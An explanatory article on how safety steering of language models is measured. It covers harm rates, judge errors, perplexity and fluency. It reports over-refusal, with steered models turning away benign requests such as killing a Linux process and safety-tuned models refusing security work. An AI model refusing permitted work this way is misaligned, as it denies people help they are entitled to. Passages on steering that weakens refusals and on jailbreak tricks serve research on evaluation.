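# Measuring what safety steering costs a text generator: harm reduction, fluency and over-refusal

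## What does it mean to steer a text generator, and what can it cost?

Steering a language model means deliberately shifting what it writes by changing its prompt, the rule that picks its words, its internal activations or its trained weights. People steer models towards a tone or a personality trait, but a large share of the research concerns safety, where developers want models to produce fewer insults or give less help to someone planning a crime. The same change can damage ordinary answers. A steered model may write clumsy sentences, turn away harmless questions or make arithmetic mistakes it didn't make before. Researchers measure the gain and the damage with different tests, and a method that seems to do little damage on one test can seem to do much more on another.

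### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. The model turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which makes its own adjustments. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta that recurs in steering experiments, has 32 layers, and each token's list has 4,096 entries. After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function known as the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

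P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. After "The soup is too", the token "hot" might get a probability of 0.5, "salty" 0.3 and "Tuesday" almost 0. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a marker that ends the reply. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an odd early choice can disrupt everything after it.

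### Four places to intervene

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which describes an IBM software toolkit, sorts steering methods by where they enter this process. The simplest place is the prompt. A developer adds text before the user's request, such as an instruction to stay polite, and does not change the model.

Decoding is the step that turns scores into a chosen token, and a developer can interfere there too. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tried a crude version: a filter that set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero. A subtler version came from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*. They fine-tuned one helper model on non-toxic comments and another on toxic ones, and at every step added the difference between the helpers' scores to the scores of the main model:

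z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

A token loses probability when the toxic helper scores it higher than the non-toxic one does, and the multiplier α sets by how much. The method needs only output scores, so Liu and colleagues could apply it to GPT-3 through OpenAI's public API, which returned just the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

Changing the weights means training the model further. Gehman and colleagues did this by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 150,000 web documents with very low toxicity scores. The new weights affect every later reply, with no extra step at generation time. The remaining option is to alter the model's activations, which are temporary, while it computes a reply. This leaves the weights unchanged.

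Some methods fit more than one of these categories. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) used prompts to change decoding. They ran the model three times for each token: on the plain text, on the text preceded by a set of polite sentences, and on the text preceded by a set of offensive ones. They then raised the probability of tokens that were more likely after the polite sentences than after the offensive ones.

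### Editing activations

The basic form of activation steering is an addition:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector, or h′ = h + αv

The vector v points towards a behaviour, and the steering strength α sets how far the edit moves the activations along v, with a negative α moving them the opposite way. To obtain v, researchers write two sets of examples, such as requests followed by a refusal and the same requests followed by a helpful answer. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer (usually at the last token), average each set and subtract one average from the other.

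Suppose an activation had two entries instead of thousands. If the average is (3, 1) over the refusals and (1, 1) over the helpful answers, the vector is (2, 0). At a strength of 0.5 the edit turns an activation of (1.5, 4) into (2.5, 4), which is more like a refusal in its first entry and unchanged in its second. Researchers can also remove a direction instead of adding to it. They compute how much of the activation lies along v and subtract exactly that:

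h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

In the example this leaves (0, 4), and later layers receive no signal along that direction from the edited activation.

Methods for building a steering vector differ mainly in how many examples they average. Activation Addition uses a single contrasting pair, while Contrastive Activation Addition takes the mean difference over many pairs (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). The number of examples affects how much the vector damages the model's performance. The two sentences in a single pair differ in wording and length as well as in the intended behaviour, and all of those differences end up in the vector. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested vectors on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A vector built from one example left Llama 3 70B 60% below its unsteered score, while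 one built from 89 examples left it 8.4% below.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) explains why simple addition works by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in its activations. The survey finds good evidence that some concepts are encoded this way, but much less evidence that all are. It also suggests that steering has side effects because a network may represent more concepts than its activations have entries. The directions then overlap, and a push along one disturbs others.

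### Three kinds of cost

Someone might ask a model how to kill process 4312 on a Linux machine. This is a benign prompt, meaning a request the model should answer, and the correct command is "kill 4312".

Fluency is how natural and readable a text is, regardless of whether it is correct or useful. A model that has lost fluency might give the correct command for stopping a process in a garbled sentence, such as "For the process stopping, is to type kill 4312 the terminal in."

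Another model might reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing." This is over-refusal, which means refusing all or part of a request that the model should have answered. The English is flawless, and the model may be as able as ever to produce the command.

If steering worsens task performance, the generator might reply, "Type ls 4312 and press Enter, and the process will stop." This reply is fluent and isn't a refusal, but it is wrong because "ls" lists files. Each of these invented replies fails in only one way, so a test for one kind of failure would miss the other two.

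In real measurements, too, steering can reduce one quality much more than another. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, steered Google's Gemma-2-2B towards assigned concepts and used another language model to grade the replies from 0 to 2. With A-PSR, a method that learns to vary its strength from token to token, replies lost 0.484 points for relevance to the user's instruction and only 0.068 for fluency. Some of the lost relevance was inherent in the task, which was to bring in concepts that had little to do with the question. Even so, a fluency score alone would have made the method appear to barely reduce the quality of the replies.

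Steering can also cause over-refusal before it degrades the text. *Genesis Steering* (2026) gives sample replies from Tülu-3-8B, an open chat model, steered with a vector that promotes refusal. At one strength the model refuses benign prompts, and at a higher strength its text degenerates. The paper gives samples for only one prompt per benchmark, so they show that this happens, but not how often.

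Steering can harm performance on some tasks more than others. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering strengths for four chat models so that estimated losses on three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, stayed within three percentage points. The same settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by an average of 10.24 points. Raj tested each setting on only 64 of those problems, and only 14 of the 56 results support a drop after accounting for sampling error, so the average deserves more weight than most of the individual figures.

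Steering can reduce accuracy and coherence at the same time. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues steered Llama models by adjusting internal features. On the 8B model, accuracy fell from 66% to 46% and the coherence score fell from 4.62 to 2.24. A simple prompt changed behaviour only modestly, but performance matched that of the unsteered model. These results come from one steering method, one benchmark and one family of models.

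### Why a safety figure alone is uninformative

Researchers usually report safety results as an unsafe rate, the share of responses to a fixed set of prompts that a stated judge labels harmful. A program that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" has an unsafe rate of zero, and so does one that prints random letters. The unsafe rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish either program from a model that declines harmful requests and answers the rest well.

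The problem remains in less extreme cases. Suppose an unsteered model is given 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, and it gives 20 harmful replies and refuses 2 of the benign prompts. Method A reduces the harmful replies to 4 and raises the benign refusals to 5. Method B reduces the harmful replies to 1 but refuses 60 benign prompts. Judged by unsafe rate alone, B is better than A (1% versus 4%), though few people would choose to use it.

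Something close to method B appears in experiments. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts for a range of steering directions at several strengths. Both rates rose as the strength increased. The gap between the two rates indicates how selective a direction is. The directions differed in selectivity at moderate strengths but behaved almost identically at high strength. Someone who saw only the harmful prompts would have recorded steady improvement. Researchers can detect the rise in benign refusals by running a set of benign prompts, called a benign control set, before and after the intervention.

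### From toxicity and perplexity to refusal

Early researchers on steering for safety considered a different side effect. They wanted to detoxify models, which means stopping them from producing insulting or hateful text, and the models they used were not chatbots. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and gave the first halves to models such as GPT-2 to complete. They generally sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the harmless openings.

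In an appendix to that paper, Gehman and colleagues used perplexity to check that their detoxified models could still predict ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, with lower values meaning more predictable. It rose only slightly, from 18.04 for plain GPT-2 to at most 19.00 for the versions they checked, and they concluded that detoxification had not weakened the model. But the test used text written by people, so it gave no direct evidence about how the steered models' own sentences read.

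A year later, Liu and colleagues included perplexity in their main results, reporting it beside toxicity for each method. They measured it on the generated text itself, using the larger GPT-2 XL as the scoring model. Plain GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, at a perplexity of 25.45. DExperts reduced the share to 12.8% and raised perplexity to 32.41. GeDi, an earlier decoding method, reduced the share to 21.7% but raised perplexity to 60.03, more than twice that of plain GPT-2.

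Measuring toxicity together with perplexity soon became routine. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *GOODTRIEVER*, reused Liu and colleagues' 10,000 prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt and GPT-2 XL as the perplexity scorer. They also counted distinct word sequences, because low perplexity combined with low diversity is a sign of repetitive text. Detoxification researchers still pair toxicity with perplexity. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), for example, does so for models that have had no safety training, using Llama 3.1 70B to score text from the 8B version.

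None of this required a measure of refusal. GPT-2 only continues text, and half a sentence from a web page contains no request to refuse. Developers train chat models, however, to answer requests and to refuse some of them. Refusal became the usual safe reply, and much safety steering came to aim at producing more refusals. A stock refusal is also grammatical and easy to predict, so perplexity is a poor way to detect refusals spreading to benign prompts.

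Studies of chat models therefore use other measurements. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures the success rate of harmful requests, the refusal rate on 250 benign prompts that look harmful, and accuracy on MMLU, but not perplexity. It cites a finding by Campbell and colleagues that models fine-tuned for safety tend to over-refuse, especially on tasks such as securing computer systems and analysing malware.

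## How is a reduction in harm measured?

For a chat model, researchers usually measure a reduction in harm by comparing the unsafe rate before and after steering, with the same prompts and the same judge. The rate depends heavily on the prompts. For *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 900 harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, such as running a film's crowdfunding campaign. A language model rewrote the weak prompts until a small Qwen model gave harmful answers to most of them. Without steering, that Qwen model had an unsafe rate of 90.3% on the finished set but about 50% on three established collections of harmful prompts. Neither figure estimates how often the model would do harm in ordinary use, where most requests are innocent. The rate also doesn't measure severity. A vague hint and a complete set of instructions each count as one unsafe response, so steering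 could make harmful answers much less detailed without lowering the rate.

### Points and proportions

If the rate of harmful responses falls from 20% to 5%, it drops by 15 percentage points, or three quarters of the original rate. A fall from 2% to 0.5% is also three quarters, but only 1.5 points. Over 1,000 prompts, the first fall removes 150 harmful responses and the second removes 15.

A relative reduction also depends on the baseline. Ding and colleagues report that their method reduced harmful responses by 39.8% compared with CorrSteer-A, the strongest earlier method they tested. The rate fell from 43.7% to 26.3%, a difference of 17.4 points. Compared with the unsteered model's rate of 90.3%, the reduction is 64 points, or 71%.

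### The worst of 25 continuations

Detoxification research mostly uses two other measures, which Gehman and colleagues defined in 2020. For both, the model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, because the same prompt can lead to both harmless and insulting text. The Perspective API then scores each continuation from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is two thirds.

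Both measures count only the worst continuation, so a prompt that produces one insult in 25 tries can count the same as a prompt that produces 25. The toxic fraction, the share of continuations classed as toxic, separates the two cases. Perspective's score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a high score does not mean that the text is especially vicious.

*Aya Model* (2024) points out that both measures also rise with the number of continuations. Suppose each continuation independently has a 20% chance of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.8²⁵, or 99.6%. If steering halves the risk per continuation to 10%, that chance is still 92.8%, although the model writes half as much toxic text. The measure is much more sensitive at low risks, where halving the risk per continuation from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance from 22% to 12%.

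The original experiments contain an uneven comparison of this kind. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, a slow method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust activations, but 25 for a model they had retrained on non-toxic text. On harmless prompts, the toxicity probability was 17% for PPLM and 23% for the retrained model. If every prompt carried the same risk, PPLM's 17% over 10 continuations would become 37% over 25. Real prompts differ in risk, so the increase would be smaller, but the published comparison is still biased towards PPLM.

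### Ways to label a response

The easiest way to label a chat response is to search it for stock refusals. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) counts a response as a refusal if, for example, it begins with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", or contains "language model" anywhere. In a manual check of 200 responses, this method caught every refusal and nothing else. However, the check covered only one chatbot, and another model may refuse in different words, or apologise and then comply. *Angular Steering* (2025) adds two safety classifiers because phrase matching detects only memorised refusals and does not assess harm or coherence.

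A toxicity classifier such as Perspective scores the response itself. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's labels with their own on 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2, and found 88% agreement on the documents and 80% on the GPT-2 texts. The classifier has also changed over time, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts in the 2020 dataset, and the number classed as toxic dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. The expected maximum toxicity of one detoxification method, published only months earlier, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on unchanged text. A researcher who compares new scores with old published ones can therefore mistake an update to the classifier for progress. Researchers have dealt with this by rescoring all the texts together, but Perspective's last day of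 service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

A classifier that reads only the response can also miss harm that depends on the question. In *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model replying "Yes, this is common sense" when someone asks whether disabled people are a burden on the world. They used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which reads both the prompt and the response. The classifier from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, also reads both and labels whether the response carries out the request.

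Graded judges score how harmful a response is. In StrongREJECT, which *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses, a language model judges whether the response is a refusal and grades its convincingness and specificity from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. Any other response scores the average of the two grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so grades of 4 and 3 give 0.625. An answer graded 1 on both also scores zero, so a zero does not prove that the model refused. Researchers who want an unsafe rate from these scores must also choose a cut-off, and the rate depends on that choice.

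### How often judges are wrong

A judge can miss an unsafe response or flag a safe one. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured both errors for four open classifiers on 50 responses that people had labelled unsafe and 50 they had labelled safe. They then had a language model retell the responses as stories and ran the classifiers again on the stories. A human annotator relabelled the stories and agreed with every original label.

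| Judge | Unsafe missed | Safe flagged | Unsafe missed, as stories | Safe flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 36% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 10% | 70% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage is based on only 50 responses, so a single response changes it by two points and small gaps mean little. But the HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18 when only the style changed.

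General-purpose language models also make both errors when used as judges. In *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a steering method for models that take audio input, the judge flagged 43 of 314 safe responses as unsafe and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. In the human-rights benchmark *UDHRBench* (2026), Grok, Gemini and Fanar instead missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse.

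Simple percentage agreement can flatter a judge when unsafe responses are rare. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that two judges agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses about whether the model had complied unsafely. But each flagged only about 8% of them, and two judges flagging 8% at random would already agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

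κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here it is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67. One of the judges reached 0.86 against a human annotator on 185 responses. Agreement can be much weaker on subtler material. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 77.9% to 86.8% of labels for counselling dialogues, but kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39.

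Some disagreement is about what should count as harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judge models assess the same responses. The judges were more consistent about violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of that advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges labelled far less of it unsafe.

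The worst accuracy figures for automatic judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels on responses to harmful requests, many of which used tricks to get past a model's safeguards. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, judges did little better than guessing. For requests without such tricks, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses. But the audit covered only responses that another automatic judge had flagged, which excludes the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so accuracy over a complete test set should be higher.

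### Correcting for the errors

Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones. A model with a true unsafe rate of 20% gives 200 unsafe and 800 safe responses to 1,000 prompts. The judge flags 180 of the unsafe responses and 32 of the safe ones, for a reported rate of 21.2%. Steering then lowers the true rate to 5%. The judge flags 45 of the 50 unsafe responses and 38 of the 950 safe ones, for a reported rate of 8.3%. The judge's errors make a true fall of 15 percentage points, or 75%, look like a fall of 12.9 points, or 61%.

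*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation and its inverse:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the true rate, p is the reported rate, q₁ is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and q₀ is the share of safe responses that it passes. In the example, (0.083 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.90 − 1) recovers the true 5%. Researchers must estimate q₁ and q₀ from human-labelled responses, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. ShieldGemma's error rates in the table make the denominator 0.4, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of 2.5 points in the corrected rate.

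The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate before and after steering. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this judge invariance, and steering can break it by changing how a model writes. Suppose steering leaves the true unsafe rate at 20%, but the judge catches only half of the unsafe responses in the new style. The reported rate drops from 21.2% to 13.2%. Applying the correction with the old error rates gives 10.7%, so the unsafe rate appears to have fallen by nearly half even though it hasn't changed.

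Judges' error rates do shift in practice, as the retold stories showed. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses from a model without stored memories, and 112 of 678 once the model could use them. That experiment involved no steering, but it shows how much a judge's false-alarm rate can change when a model's set-up changes. It also weakens the argument in *SARSteer* that its safety gain is, if anything, underestimated because its judge flags too many responses as harmful. That follows only if the judge errs about equally often on steered and unsteered responses, and people would have to label samples of both to check.

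### When broken text looks safe

A model that answers every request with "lamp lamp lamp" can have an unsafe rate of zero, because a harm classifier correctly finds nothing harmful in the reply. If researchers instead search for refusal phrases and treat everything else as compliance, the same reply counts as unsafe. Empty output can also improve a score. *GLaM* (2021) assigns an empty continuation a toxicity of 0.0 because Perspective does not accept empty text.

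Ding and colleagues sort responses into harmful answers, refusals, other safe answers and collapsed text. With CorrSteer-A, harmful answers fell from 90.3% to 43.7%, but collapsed text rose from 0.3% to 20.3%. That increase equals about 43% of the apparent gain in safety, and it would not have been visible with only safe and unsafe labels.

Judges can also label broken text as harmful. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) edited models' activations to weaken their refusals. One of them read 30 outputs that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe and an automatic check had labelled incoherent, and all 30 were degenerate text. They therefore count a response as harmful only if it is both unsafe and coherent.

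Coherence checks can be simple rules. For example, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) rejects a response that is shorter than 15 characters or repeats a word five times in a row. A language model can apply a fuller definition. The rubric in *ORBIT* (2026) covers grammar, internal consistency and whether the answer responds to the question, and scores from two judges correlated at 0.86. Rules alone can let bad output through. On one altered 2B model, Luo and colleagues found that Llama Guard labelled 47.7% of responses unsafe even after their rule-based check, while the HarmBench classifier, which looks for completion of the request, flagged 0.8%. Under a different intervention on the same model, Llama Guard flagged 42.3% and the HarmBench classifier 36.3%.

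Researchers must then decide what to do with the responses that fail. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) excludes them, which removed about 24% of outputs for steering at one layer. This choice can determine whether harm appears to fall. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are harmful before steering, and afterwards 60 are incoherent, 16 are harmful and 24 are safe. Harm has fallen from 40% to 16% of all responses, but it is still 40% of coherent responses, so the whole reduction comes from responses becoming incoherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misaligned answers fell at the highest steering strength, although every response that was still coherent was misaligned. Reporting the share of responses that are coherent alongside the unsafe rate exposes such cases.

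### Testing on new prompts

A steering vector can pick up the topics and phrasing of the prompts used to build it, so it may work better on those prompts than on the ones users send. Luo and colleagues built their steering vectors from 150 prompts that the model had refused and between 108 and 129 that it had answered harmfully, then tested them on 160 other prompts. They repeated this with six different splits. Training raises the same concern, and Gehman and colleagues kept the documents they used to retrain GPT-2 separate from their test prompts.

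Test prompts can also influence a method through its settings. Reporting the best of ten steering strengths tried on the test set will usually overstate the benefit, because part of that setting's advantage is luck. Ding and colleagues chose their settings on separate calibration data and kept them fixed for the test. New prompts from the same collection may still share its templates and style, so the researchers also tested on other collections. CorrSteer-A did better on two of these than on the researchers' own set, but its output still collapsed on the third, AdvBench.

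## What does perplexity say about fluency?

Researchers who steer models often report perplexity as a measure of fluency, on the reasoning that clumsy or garbled sentences are hard to predict. To compute it, a scoring model goes through the text from left to right and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

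Suppose the text is "The soup is hot" and the scoring model gives its four tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 4.61, 0.69 and 1.61. Their average is 2.30, so the perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. A model that chose evenly among ten tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. If the last word were "Tuesday", with a probability of 0.00002, the perplexity would be 100. In a 40-token text with a perplexity of 10, reducing one token's probability by the same factor would raise the perplexity only to 12.6, because the average is taken over more tokens. Some papers report log-perplexity, which is the average itself, or 2.30 for the soup sentence.

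Papers on steering use "perplexity" for three measurements that differ in the scoring model and the text it scores. Higher perplexity can therefore be a bad sign in one paper and the goal in another.

### An outside model scores the steered output

Most detoxification papers use a separate model to measure the perplexity of the steered model's output, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL. A rise in perplexity means the output has become less predictable to the scoring model. Broken grammar can cause this, but so can rarer words, an unusual subject or shorter replies.

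Perplexity figures are comparable only within a study. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (Kwak, Kim and Hwang, 2022) reports a perplexity of 95.58 for DExperts, while Liu and colleagues had reported 32.41. Both studies scored the text with GPT-2 XL, but they used different prompts and steered models of different sizes.

A steered model should not be used to score its own output, because steering changes the probabilities that determine the score. Suppose a steering vector makes a model give the token "carrot" a probability of 0.95 at every step. The model will write "carrot carrot carrot", and its own perplexity for that text will be 1.05, almost the minimum of 1. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) uses an external scoring model for this reason. Scoring with the unsteered version of the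 same model would avoid the circularity, but it would also penalise any departure from that model's usual output, including the changes that the steering was meant to produce.

### The steered model scores fixed text

Researchers can instead measure the steered model's perplexity on text that people wrote, such as the Wikipedia articles in WikiText, and compare it with the unsteered model's perplexity on the same text. A higher perplexity after steering means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary English, which suggests damage beyond the behaviour that steering targeted. Gehman and colleagues ran this kind of check on their detoxified versions of GPT-2.

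The steered and unsteered models score identical tokens, so differences in length, topic and repetition can't distort the comparison. But at each step the steered model receives the correct preceding text instead of its own output, so it never has to continue from its own errors. It could therefore do almost as well on WikiText as it did before steering and still fall into repetition when it answers a question.

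A serious mistake can also have little effect on perplexity, because perplexity averages over every token. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a strong version of this for a broad class of Transformers, the design behind most current language models. Their proof concerns a task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones exactly. If such a model can copy ever longer stretches of some string with complete certainty, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. Changing one digit in a long input has very little effect on these models' predictions, so they tend to write out the familiar string instead of the altered one. Suppose a model gives 999 of the correct digits a probability of 0.999 each and the remaining correct digit 0.001. It will copy that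 digit wrongly, yet the perplexity is 1.008. Veličković and colleagues saw the same pattern, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, while another answers 85% correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.85. Their perplexities are 1.60 and 1.53, respectively. The less accurate model gets the better (lower) score because the formula penalises confident errors heavily.

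How well perplexity tracks accuracy depends on the text. Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to work out whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and tested versions saved throughout training. On new strings of the same lengths as the training strings, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so versions with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate. On much longer strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. The experiments didn't test steering or fluency, but they suggest that an unchanged WikiText score is much better evidence that a steered model still handles encyclopaedia prose well than that it still handles unusual requests well.

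### The steered model scores prepared answers

Researchers can also measure a steered model's perplexity on prewritten answers to harmful requests. *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content* (Belo, Soares and Guimaraes, 2025) uses pairs of answers, one that complies with the request and one that refuses or objects. Steering should raise perplexity on the unsafe answers, which means the model has become less likely to write them, without raising it on the safe ones.

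CALM edits the output of the model's last layer before the model converts it into token scores. It first rescales this output so that its dimensions vary equally and independently, then rotates it so that directions typical of harmful answers lie along separate axes. It sets the values along those axes to zero and reverses the rotation and rescaling, and the model then generates the next token. The paper calls these directions concepts, and their number is adjustable.

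Belo and colleagues also report an "unsafe win rate", the share of pairs in which the safe answer has the higher perplexity. In those pairs the unsafe answer is more predictable to the model, so a lower rate is better. The results for Phi-3 Instruct, a small chat model from Microsoft, were as follows.

| Setting | Perplexity, safe answers | Perplexity, unsafe answers | Unsafe win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
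| Unsteered | 2.27 | 5.16 | 4.85% |
| CALM, 10 concepts | 2.61 | 9.72 | 2.32% |
| CALM, 20 concepts | 3.82 | 18.77 | 4.34% |

With 10 concepts, perplexity rose by 88% on the unsafe answers and 15% on the safe ones, and the unsafe win rate fell by about half. With 20 concepts, the two averages were even further apart, but the win rate was almost the same as without steering. A few extreme texts can raise an average without changing the result for most pairs. For ProFS, an earlier method that CALM builds on, average perplexity on the unsafe answers reached 123.09 with 20 concepts, with a standard deviation of 699. Its unsafe win rate was 12.63%, much worse than without steering.

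The perplexity of the unsafe answers can also rise because the model has become worse at predicting everything. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, CALM with 10 concepts raised perplexity by 23% on unsafe answers and 22% on safe ones, and the unsafe win rate rose from 22.42% to 24.24%. The win rate can also be misleading on its own. On Gemma 2 Instruct with five concepts, it fell from 12.12% to 1.92%, but perplexity rose above 150 on both kinds of answer, compared with 3.66 on safe answers and 6.36 on unsafe ones without steering.

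The scores also don't necessarily carry over to what a model writes. Belo and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B judge Phi-3 Instruct's own responses to four sets of harmful prompts. With 10 concepts, CALM raised the number of harmless responses from 8 to 20 on a set whose prompts included the start of a harmful answer, but lowered it from 166 to 150, from 411 to 409 and from 105 to 101 on the other three. Phi-3 Instruct was one of the weaker cases. Across eight models, CALM produced more harmless responses than the unsteered model in 23 of 32 comparisons, although this count uses the better of two CALM settings wherever the researchers tried two.

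### Perplexity compared with judged fluency

The June 2026 study by Macocco and colleagues is the most direct test of whether perplexity tracks fluency when an outside model scores steered text. They used three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. Each came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

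They compared five ways of steering. Two were a prompt and light fine-tuning, and the other three edited activations: Contrastive Activation Addition; Inference-Time Intervention, which takes its direction from a classifier; and Linear AcT, which learns a transformation that makes activations resemble those from the desired kind of text. In one task, the model had to include a concept, such as carrots or golf, in its response to a generic prompt such as "Describe a place." Each combination of model and method produced 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of 60 concepts. The other task was to respond to provocative prompts without toxic language.

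A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, rated fluency from 0 to 2 and separately rated the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and, in the second task, toxicity. To check the judge, Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 of the continuations themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced them. Agreement, measured with a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.62 for fluency, 0.78 for the presence of the concept and 0.46 for relevance. On fluency, person and judge gave the same score in 1,004 cases and were two points apart in 15. For toxicity, on a sample of 200, kappa was 0.86.

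Macocco and colleagues computed perplexities with OLMo 2 13B, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency. This correlation is 1 if two measures put items in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders and 0 if the orders have no consistent relation. If perplexity were a good measure of fluency, the correlation would be close to −1, since low perplexity is supposed to indicate fluent text, but it was 0. The type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency.

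The correlations compare 48 averages rather than individual texts, one for each of eight models with each of five steering methods or no steering. Each average covers thousands of continuations, so the study doesn't show how well perplexity would rank two replies to the same prompt, or one model at increasing steering strengths. A rank correlation also misses relationships that change direction. If repetitive text has very low perplexity, garbled text has very high perplexity and good text lies between them, the correlation could be 0 even though both extremes are warning signs.

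Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models but is less reliable for judging single texts. Their figures give little support for using it to compare models, since the correlation of 0 comes from comparing averages across models and methods.

The fluency correlations also come only from the task of adding concepts. Activation steering often failed there by repeating the concept over and over, which a type-token ratio detects. Safety steering may damage text in other ways, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for methods with subtler effects on fluency.

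Activation steering could introduce the concept in the base version of each model, but fluency and relevance fell sharply when it did. It hardly worked in the instruction-tuned versions, where continuations were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones and fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2. A high fluency score can thus mean that steering has done almost nothing. The difference between versions was smaller for toxicity, which steering usually reduced at least slightly in the instruction-tuned models. However, instruction tuning does not always prevent degradation, since Tülu-3-8B produced degenerate text under a strong refusal vector.

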